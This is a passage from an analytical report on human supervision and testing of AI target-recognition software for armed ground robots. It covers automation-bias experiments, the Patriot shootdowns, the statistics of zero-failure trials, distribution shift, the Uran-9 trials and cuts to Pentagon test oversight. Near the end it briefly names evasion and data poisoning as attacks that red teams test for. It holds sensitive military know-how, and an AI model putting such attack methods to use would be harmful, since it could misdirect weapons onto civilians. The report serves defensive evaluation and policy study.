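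Long practice with the software may make operators' judgement less independent of it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. They also extended its bias to ambiguous images. If operators learn what an armed person looks like from the boxes the software draws, they may come to share its mistakes, and a test with the software switched off would not restore their independent judgement.

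### Experiments with advice

People rely too heavily on automated aids, even fairly poor ones. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001), 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Relying on the aid too much was about twice as common as relying on it too little, with rates of 0.27 and 0.13. This was true at all three levels of reliability, even though an aid that is right 60 percent of the time is only slightly better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

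Some identification aids can confirm a friend but not an enemy. The aid sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier answers. If no answer comes, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), 24 people used a simulated aid of this kind at different levels of reliability, and half of them were told how reliable it was. The study measured reliance by how far the aid shifted a person's criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before judging a target to be an enemy. The shift matched the aid's reliability better among people who had been told how reliable it was.

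*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot's random advice would change how people identified targets. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot randomly agreed or disagreed. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

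When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory version reversed their answers 58.3 percent of the time, and the 423 people in an online version did so 67.3 percent. In the laboratory, 72.1 percent of first answers were correct, but only 53.8 percent of final answers were correct when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. A humanlike appearance made little difference, as people still reversed their answers 65.1 percent of the time when a plain machine showed its disagreement in a text box, much as a targeting screen would.

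Random advice carries no information, so it should not have changed anyone's criterion. But the participants had no good way to discover that the advice was random, because nobody told them which answers were right. They were also unsure of their first answers. Those who gave in to the robot had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, and those who kept their answer at about 66.

A much larger experiment found that a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, and then usually received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of changing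 their answer rose from 20 percent for those with the least background in AI to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

Some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so switching measures reliance on the AI rather than error. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answers. Those who got all five right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

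#### Tests with future officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted a trial as automation bias when a person switched to the AI's wrong answer in an easier round, where the picture contained enough information to check it. This happened in 3.9 percent of the cadets' trials and 9.0 percent of the public's, though the trials counted seem to include those where the AI was right. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and the public had an 18.2 percent chance.

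The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is probably inflated. The number of trials is about what it would be if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, even those where the person's first answer already matched the advice. People who were right from the start would then count as having rejected the advice, though they had no reason to switch.

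*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that most closely resembles operating a ground robot's gun. In this Australian study, 81 trainee officers acted as gunners at a remote weapon station 500 metres from a checkpoint. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared near friendly troops and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone, and they chose whether to shoot. Labels imitating those of recognition software were correct, wrong or absent. In the first round, 54 trainees saw clear clips. The other 27 saw the same clips darkened and blurred in a second round.

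The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. This is weak evidence that labels don't matter in general, because 27 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the labels were wrong half the time. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, but an operator whose software has been right all week would have much more reason to trust it.

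The trainees made some serious mistakes that the labels did not cause. One of the harmless objects was a camera with an unusual shape. Using a model, the researchers estimate that when a figure in military clothing held this camera and the label was wrong, trainees correctly held fire only 32 percent of the time in the clear clips and 20 percent in the blurred ones, and shot the rest of the time. They were overwhelmingly confident even in their wrong decisions, and were more confident when the picture was blurred.

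Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot. They report that in the clear clips trainees were right 96 percent of the time when they should have held fire, and 69 percent of the time when they should have shot. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the camera result, but they fit it much better if 96 percent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 69 percent is the share of shots that were right. On that reading, about three shots in ten hit somebody holding a camera or a phone. For the farmer with the hoe, this would be worse than automation bias, because an operator who ignored the software completely might make the same mistake.

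#### Why the results differ

The share of people who followed bad advice ranges from about two-thirds in one experiment to nearly none in another. Part of the gap comes from different measures. Holbrook and colleagues report how often people gave in when the robot contradicted them, while Kahn and colleagues report how often they switched when the AI was wrong. But people also seem to rely on a machine most when they cannot check for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had flashed past, while the cadets and the Australian trainees could still see, or had just seen, what they were judging. An operator looking at a figure 15 pixels tall at dusk may be closer to Holbrook's participants, because the image lacks the detail needed to judge it.

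### What volunteers and simulations cannot show

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test vigilance. The Australian session took about 20 minutes, and the West Point survey took a median of 12. Most of them also did not test errors of omission. In the aircraft task, participants had to judge every aircraft, one at a time, so they could not overlook one that the AI had failed to mention.

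Volunteers also know that nobody will die. Danger might make people more careful, or quicker to accept an answer that ends their uncertainty. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests they took the pretence seriously, but the researchers said their task did not resemble real targeting. No laboratory can reproduce the strong reason to approve that a soldier has when friends are under fire.

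Asking people how they behave is a poor substitute for observing them. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), people who received a robot's advice on a military dilemma often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following the advice blindly. The West Point cadets were also more worried about AI's dangers than the public was. These answers show what people think of AI, but Holbrook's participants might have said the same before reversing two answers in three.

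*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) evaluated crews' performance and their trust in the team as they worked with armed uncrewed vehicles during live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Whether a crew's high trust is sensible or dangerous depends on how often the machine is right. CSET's *Trusted Partners* found that much of the research on trust concerned ordinary automation or older expert systems, with notably less on AI and autonomous systems.

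Researchers could test how well supervisors catch mistakes by having trained operators oversee a realistic robot for a shift of several hours. The software would be nearly always right, but the researchers would insert a few wrong labels and a few unmarked civilians. No published experiment has done this with armed ground robots.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People have supervised automatic weapons for much longer in air defence. The American Patriot system classifies aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire automatically or after a human approves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which the automated tracking and the system for identifying friendly aircraft went wrong, and the units usually defaulted to the automatic settings.

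On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models worldwide rather than the few that Iraq might have. The Tornado's descent met these criteria. The aircraft's transponder also failed to answer the battery's query, probably because of a power fault.

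The misclassification of the Tornado was a competence failure combined with a broken part, and the battery's crew had about a minute to catch it. They knew little about the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. According to the summary, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

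On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The commander ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", but had not judged a target or decided to shoot at one. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without a separate order.

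Two of the three mechanisms affected the Patriot crew in the Tornado case. Training encouraged automation bias, and the missing equipment deprived the crew of situational awareness. There is no sign that boredom played a part. The accidents also show how base rates can lead to errors even in a good system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot units, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare mistake was likely to occur.

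Two accidents cannot provide an error rate for ground robots, and the Patriot crews' task was harder in some ways and easier in others. The crews feared for their own lives, while a robot's operator may be ten kilometres away and can more often wait. But friendly aircraft are easier to identify than a farmer, because they usually carry transponders and follow agreed routes.

People have also killed by overruling a machine that was right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An army that trained its operators only to doubt their software could cause accidents like this one while preventing those that come from trusting a mistaken machine.

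### Review times in Gaza and Iran

Two recent cases often cited in arguments about rushed approval involve software that proposes targets to staff, rather than a robot's gun. The review time has not been established in either case.

Israel used a program called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected combatants. Early press reports said that officers had only seconds to review each name before a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders would accept under their rules of engagement. If they are right, the threshold that senior officers set mattered more than individual reviewers' automation bias, though this would not make the strikes more accurate.

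In the 2026 war against Iran, US forces struck thousands of targets in a short time. US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This delivery time does not indicate how long anyone then spent examining a target, or how many proposals the commanders rejected.

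Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of the 2,000 were surely not checking targets, but faster targeting with a smaller staff may leave fewer people who know something that the software does not.

### Which remedies work

*Training* has the most encouraging evidence, though it is indirect. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were already better at the aircraft task before they saw any advice, getting 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the public. They also took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores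 and AI background, but they did not test which part of a cadet's education might explain it.

The content of the training matters, since the Tornado's attackers were fully trained too. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (2008) proposes teaching soldiers to counter their own expectations, which become more dangerous under stress and lack of sleep. The paper is a research agenda without measured results. The obvious version for robot operators would be practice on many false alarms, including tools that look like weapons.

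Explanations from the machine can backfire. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best designs lead people to verify the machine's answer independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to digest can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. "Armed person: long object on shoulder" might help an operator who then looks for a magazine and a stock, but it gives an operator with only a second and a half to decide another reason to approve.

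*Displaying uncertainty* works better than hiding it, at least with simple aids. Wang and colleagues' participants adjusted their reliance more appropriately when they knew how reliable the aid was. Cadets also responded to how well the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5 percent of trials when it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The matched members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. So a reliability figure may help only people who have learned to use it. The figure must also be accurate for the place where the robot is, and software often reports high confidence in wrong answers in unfamiliar surroundings.

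Holbrook and colleagues suggest forced delays and other ways of making people think before they see or accept advice. Their evidence is an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust in advice about healthy meals. In their own experiments, participants could deliberate with the image on the screen for as long as they wanted, and they committed to an answer before hearing the robot's opinion. Most still gave in to the robot, so these conditions were evidently not enough protection.

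Extra time is useful when it brings new information. Another ten seconds of video might show the farmer swing the hoe, and a few more seconds of radar might have saved the Tornado, but ten more seconds with a still image of 15 pixels would add very little. But a check does not have to be slow. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* found, unexpectedly, that an identification aid on a rifle did not slow soldiers' reactions by any practical amount.

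A second reviewer would help greatly if the two people's errors were independent. Suppose both must approve, and each approves 90 percent of real targets and 20 percent of false nominations. Adding the second reviewer then reduces the false nominations that pass from about six to one, and the real targets approved from 17 to 15. If both reviewers look at the same blurred picture and make the same mistakes, about 20 false nominations still pass, each recorded with two human approvals.

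None of these experiments tested a second reviewer, but in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, a human analyst with extensive training changed more minds than any other adviser, including the AI. This suggests that a second reviewer who knows a colleague has approved the shot may defer to the colleague instead of the software. The second reviewer should therefore judge the figure before hearing the first person's answer, preferably using a different camera. Neither is possible on a robot with one camera and a four-second window.

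## What testing can show before a weapon is used

An operator will fail to stop some of the software's mistakes, so an army needs to know how often the robot makes them before sending it near people. Testing can measure the rate of common mistakes well, but measuring the rate of rare ones takes far more trials than most people expect. The results apply only to conditions like those of the test.

### Good averages and grave errors

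Testers can examine the recognition software alone, the whole robot, or the robot together with its operator. Testing the software alone is quick, because a computer can run it on thousands of labelled pictures overnight. Testing the whole robot adds the camera, the tracker and the gun mount, so it can reveal errors such as the tracker switching from one person to another when both pass behind the same wall. Only a test with an operator shows how often the robot and operator together would shoot the wrong person.

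The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing single parts first, such as a target detector and its camera, and building up to complete vehicles. Tests that cover many situations have to simplify them, while the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many.

A high average score can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a developer tests two versions of the software on 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show people carrying tools:

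| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,900 other pictures | 50 | 10 |
| Errors on 100 people carrying tools | 60 | 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.9% | 99.0% |

Version B has the higher overall accuracy, but it mislabels nine out of ten people carrying tools. Every error counts equally toward overall accuracy, whether it delays the operator by a second or kills a farmer. Testers can report the results for people with tools separately, but only if the test includes enough of them.

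An error rate also needs a clear denominator. "One wrong target in 1,000" could refer to 1,000 people seen, 1,000 alerts or 1,000 shots. Here it means that the robot and its operator together would have fired in one of every 1,000 encounters with people who are not lawful targets. At that rate, a robot that meets 50 civilians a day would fire on one of them about every 20 days. A hundred such robots would fire on about five civilians a day.

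### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the robot and its operator have an unknown chance *p* of choosing a wrong target in any one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ.

In an earlier example, the software and its operator together approved fire on 0.6 percent of non-targets. A robot that would fire on civilians at that rate has about a 55 percent chance (0.994¹⁰⁰) of getting a perfect score in a demonstration with 100 trials.

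To find out what a clean record rules out, testers look for the highest error rate that could still plausibly have produced it. By convention, they stop at the rate that would give so clean a record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate. For large *n* it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The number of trials needed grows in step with the strictness of the claim:

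| Claim: fewer than one wrong target in | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29 |
| 100 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 10,000 | 29,956 |

If each trial takes five minutes, 2,995 trials would fill about 31 eight-hour days, which an army could manage. The 29,956 trials for the stricter claim would fill 312 days. The trials only rule out rates worse than the limit, so a robot that passes may be much better than the limit.

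A single error raises the number of trials needed for the one-in-1,000 claim from 2,995 to about 4,740, and a second raises it to about 6,300. A higher confidence level also requires more trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a general formula that lets researchers choose the confidence level. By that formula, it takes 4,603 trials without an error to show with 99 percent confidence that the error rate is at most one in 1,000.

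Medical researchers use the same calculation when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that they also have to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Similarly, someone on a test range has to record who each figure was and which one the gun followed. Otherwise, a trial in which the gun followed the wrong target could be counted as error-free.

Developers of self-driving cars have the same statistical problem with much rarer events. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence. An army might accept a less demanding limit than a car maker, but it has to stage most of its test encounters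 with actors or dummies, whereas a car meets other traffic on ordinary drives.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so that one result does not make another more likely. Suppose 60 actors each walk past the robot 50 times and it never picks a wrong target. If the software classifies people mainly by build, clothes and tool, its output for each actor will be nearly the same all 50 times, and testers will learn little more from the 3,000 passes than from one pass per actor. The upper limit for 60 clean trials is 4.9 percent, almost 50 times the limit for 3,000. Video makes it even easier to overcount independent trials, since ten seconds of one farmer can provide 300 pictures.

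Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied how much it should matter that tests may not be independent, with examples from nuclear plants and self-driving cars. Assuming independence sometimes did no harm. In other scenarios, a perfect record gave less confidence in the system than a record with some failures, because tests that are too much alike can produce a perfect record even for an unreliable system. A cautious assessor has to allow for that possibility, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

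Testing is also difficult because a weapon may meet so many different situations. Only five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, four levels of light, five distances, ten postures and ten carried objects produce 40,000 combinations. Running 2,995 trials in each would take about 120 million trials. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook puts the number of conditions and scenarios that an autonomous system may meet at billions to trillions.

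Testers can avoid most of this work by drawing encounters at random, in the proportions the robot will meet. The limit then applies to the whole mix, but the limit for any uncommon part of it is much weaker. If 1 percent of the encounters involve people carrying tools, 2,995 trials include about 30 of them. Even if the robot makes no mistakes in those 30, its error rate for people with tools could be as high as 9.5 percent.

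The guidebook recommends running large batches of cheap tests to find the conditions where the software starts to fail, then running the expensive trials near those conditions. This works well for finding faults, but it deliberately over-represents hard cases, so testers can't put the resulting error count directly into the formula. They need a separate random sample to estimate how often the robot will fail in service.

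A software update weakens the evidence from earlier trials because those trials tested a different program. Van Woerden and colleagues' retrained model improved on clear photographs but became less robust to snow, so a developer cannot assume that an update keeps the old strengths. Testers who run 500 failure-free trials a week would reach 2,995 in six weeks. If the developer changes the model every week and the count restarts, they never get beyond 500, which supports an upper limit of only about 0.6 percent on the failure rate.

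Rerunning stored video on each new software version reveals some of the errors an update introduces overnight, but it does not test the operator or the moving gun. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain their models and what retesting follows. Retraining can change a model's behavior even without new data, because several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. Compressing a model to fit the robot's own computer can also change its behavior.

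Engineers can base their confidence in a system on the precautions taken in building it as well as on test results. *Driving to Safety* bases all confidence on miles driven, but a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, objected that in practice nobody builds a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. The contributor described later work that takes account of changes to a car or its use, but added that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the confidence that existed before the driving began. According to Salako and Zhao, an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose more of it, even if the test results are favourable.

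A mechanical stop that keeps the gun from turning towards the village could provide confidence in the robot at the tree line before it is used. An engineer can check the stop without testing the robot on a sample of thousands of farmers, but has no comparable way to inspect a recognition model and confirm that it can distinguish a hoe from a rifle.

### New surroundings and deliberate deception

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system and those in which it is used. The scene may look different, for example when snow covers a field that was green during the tests. The mix of people in view may change, as when families return to an empty village. The same appearance may also come to mean something different. If the software has learned to associate camouflage jackets with soldiers, and villagers start wearing army surplus in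 winter, it will mislabel more villagers as soldiers even though the images are as clear as before.

Software may pass a test for a reason that holds only on the test range. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a car that has learned to stop for a certain shade of red instead of for stop signs. The car would stop correctly every time on a test route where only the stop signs are that shade.

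Armies also change how they use their equipment. According to the guidebook, the American GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was designed for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The crews could judge whether the new method worked as they developed it. Software can't make that judgment when an army moves it from an evacuated trench line to a village, so somebody has to notice that the earlier tests no longer apply.

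Part of the remedy is to keep some test data secret. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers must hold an independent set of data that they never share with the developers and that has no examples in common with the training data. It must include kinds of examples that are new to the software. A developer who could see this set might tune the software to it, perhaps without meaning to, and the score would then be a poor measure of how the software handles unfamiliar scenes. The testers still have to guess which unfamiliar scenes to include.

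Test results are a less reliable guide to how often a robot will err when an enemy is looking for its weaknesses. The zero-failure formula is valid only if encounters occur without regard to those weaknesses, but an enemy who finds one can recreate the same situation repeatedly. A robot that errs once in 10,000 ordinary encounters could then err in most of the encounters the enemy arranges. The enemy may use deception to hide soldiers or to make the robot waste ammunition on decoys. Deception might also draw the robot's fire onto civilians.

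The manual requires tests against several forms of interference, including evasion (manipulating the system's inputs) and data poisoning (corrupting its training data). Teams that play the enemy can show that a weakness exists, but they can't produce an error rate for the battlefield, because how often the weakness causes errors depends on what the real enemy discovers and chooses to do.

### What simulation adds

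In a simulation, software acts in an artificial world that can run faster than real time. Testers can place children beside a target, or have a soldier surrender just before a shot, without endangering anyone. They can also repeat a scene with only one detail changed, such as a hoe in place of a rifle. This is nearly impossible outdoors because the light and the actors never stay the same. According to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, simulated tests can cover trillions of scenarios.

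Simulation tests are especially useful if the simulated vehicle runs the same software as the real one. In a chapter of *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, Andreas Tolk makes this argument for wider use of simulation. Operators can also take part at their normal screens, which lets researchers test whether an operator notices a wrong label late in a long shift.

A million simulated encounters without an error give an upper limit of three errors in a million, but only for the simulated world. Real thermal cameras have noise and dirty lenses, and warm stones show up in their images. Programmers may have left these out. Simulated people also do only what the designers programmed them to do, and a designer who has never lived on a farm may not think of someone clearing a ditch at dusk. Engineers call the difference between simulation and the real world the reality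 gap.

Testers measure the gap between simulation and reality by comparing the simulation's predictions with live trials. This works well for common events but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the simulation predicts one wrong target in 1,000 encounters at dusk, and 300 live encounters at dusk produce none. That result is consistent with the prediction, but also with an error rate almost ten times as high. Confirming the prediction would take thousands of live trials, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

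The guidebook's claim that simulation ensures comprehensive testing by addressing all operational conditions and edge cases is therefore too strong. The guidebook also lists the reality gap and overreliance on simulated results among simulation's problems, and it treats simulation as a complement to live testing. Simulation is most valuable for finding faults. If the software confuses a simulated hoe with a rifle at a certain angle, testers can take a real hoe to a field and check within an hour. Finding no faults in simulation is much weaker evidence about how the software will perform in the field.

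### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 shows how far a machine can fall short of its specifications outside the test range. It is a tracked robot the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm gun and anti-tank missiles. Russia tried it in Syria. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports that Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, described its faults at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018.

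Operators were supposed to control the robot from about 2,800 metres away, but Task & Purpose reports that the reliable range among low-rise buildings was 300 to 500 metres. The testers also recorded 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* adds that the sensors could not detect enemies beyond about two kilometres, although their official daytime range was about six.

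| Reported fault | What it concerned |
|---|---|
| Short control range and 19 losses of control | Radio link |
| Targets visible only to about two kilometres | Cameras and sights |
| Accurate fire only when stationary | Stabilisation of the gun and sights |
| Delays and a failure of the 30 mm gun | Weapon |
| Unreliable rollers and suspension springs | Running gear |

None of these faults concerned autonomous targeting. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, the Uran-9 had to be operated remotely, and its designers were still working to make it more autonomous. The trials therefore provide no evidence about how well software distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The losses of control are not evidence that the robot acted on its own either, because the published accounts do not make clear what happened to it during them.

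The faults still matter for supervision, because a supervisor needs a clear picture and a working link. An analysis by the arms company BAE Systems found the sensors useless while the vehicle was moving and described significant delays in carrying out fire commands, according to UNITED24 Media, which is backed by the Ukrainian government.

Most of the English-language accounts rely on Anisimov's paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But Anisimov, a researcher at the ministry's own institute, had little reason to exaggerate the failures of a Russian weapon. The trials also served their purpose by revealing how a few low buildings affected the radio link, which demonstrations on open ground might never have shown.

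### The American test office

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that these operational tests are meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications. The armed services carry out the tests, and DOT&E gives an independent second opinion. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam.

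On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that redundant and non-essential functions were affecting the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The office would shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025).

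Some of the civilian posts have since returned. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. It lists 19, four and five posts on those dates for the area that covers land warfare. The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

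Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

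In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth asking him to reverse the cuts. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), puts the number of civilian posts before the cuts at 126, while GAO's breakdown gives 89. It also notes that the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. Congress had given the testing office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of such programmes, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

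That route matters for ground robots because staff at the test office fear that the armed services could use it to avoid some operational tests. The office's legal duty covers major programmes, most of which qualify because of their cost, so a cheap robot may never be covered. In that case, the robot's absence from the list of programmes the office oversees would matter more than the office's loss of expertise in land warfare.

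The office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Those reports would not have given an error rate for every weapon, but they were one of the few places where the public could learn that a weapon had failed its tests.

### Guidance for testing military AI

Aircraft testing has a much longer institutional history than ground robot testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) traces the American approach to 1951, when the Air Force set up a test centre to standardise its procedures and reduce accidents. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) found that there were still no quantitative standards for robots that drive off-road, and that developers had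 staged most demonstrations of obstacle detection on roads, in much easier conditions than real operations.

Current American guidance is far more detailed. Instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The 2024 manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. Testers must check how the software performs inside the complete system, and whether users can predict its actions and recognise when it behaves unexpectedly. This would include whether the operator can notice a wrong label. The manual sets no maximum error rate, so each programme has to choose its own.

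The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, because the Pentagon did not consider its test procedures for them mature. Recognition software like that which labels the farmer normally learns from labelled examples, and the manual covers this type of AI best. It would not cover a generative model that a robot used to interpret a scene.

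The 2025 autonomy guidebook does not cover automated tasks on systems that people operate, which might leave out a remotely controlled robot whose software only nominates targets. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a better fit for that robot. A programme manager who treated the robot as "not autonomous" and did not consult this second guidebook could miss advice about the software that chooses what the operator sees.

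### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are bound by the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. This review is separate from the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons.

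The law of armed conflict does not generally prohibit armed forces from delegating functions to autonomous systems, according to the preface to Williams and Scharre's volume. A legal reviewer therefore has to consider the particular robot and how the army expects to use it. The law forbids indiscriminate weapons, which are those that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. To decide whether a robot is indiscriminate, the reviewer needs to know how often and where it picks the wrong person.

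The lawyer reviewing the weapon depends on the testers' results, and the two can easily misunderstand each other. A report of "98.9 percent accuracy" may reassure someone who does not know that the system mislabelled most of the people carrying tools. The law does not set an acceptable error rate. A reviewer could reasonably approve the robot for use against vehicles on a road that civilians have left, but reject it for use against people near a village.

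Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. The article also does not specify when a software update makes a weapon new. A better map display surely does not, but adding "armed person" to a target list that previously contained only vehicles changes whom the weapon can attack and should lead to another review. Smaller updates are harder to judge because retraining can alter many decisions without changing the list.

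### The case for fielding early

An army at war may decide that it cannot wait for thousands of clean trials. If soldiers are dying in a job that a robot could do, more of them will die during a year of testing. The enemy also changes its tactics and camouflage in that year, so even careful test results may be out of date. Only real use exposes the robot to actual battlefield conditions, where engineers can find and correct faults that no test designer would have imagined.

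The alternative to the robot may be artillery, or a frightened machine-gunner firing along the whole tree line, rather than a careful soldier. A robot with an unknown error rate might still harm fewer civilians than either. Some of the usual test precautions may be unnecessary. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed vehicles because their failures pose a different risk to human life from those of crewed vehicles.

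These are good arguments for testing faster, but weaker ones for giving untested software a role in shooting people. The army benefits from what it learns by using the robot, while civilians who never agreed to take part bear much of the risk. Comparing the robot with artillery or a frightened gunner also requires an error rate for each, and nobody has one for an untested robot. Engineers can learn only from mistakes that someone discovers. When a car under test hits a pedestrian, the accident is obvious, but when a robot kills a farmer, its operator may record the victim as a soldier.

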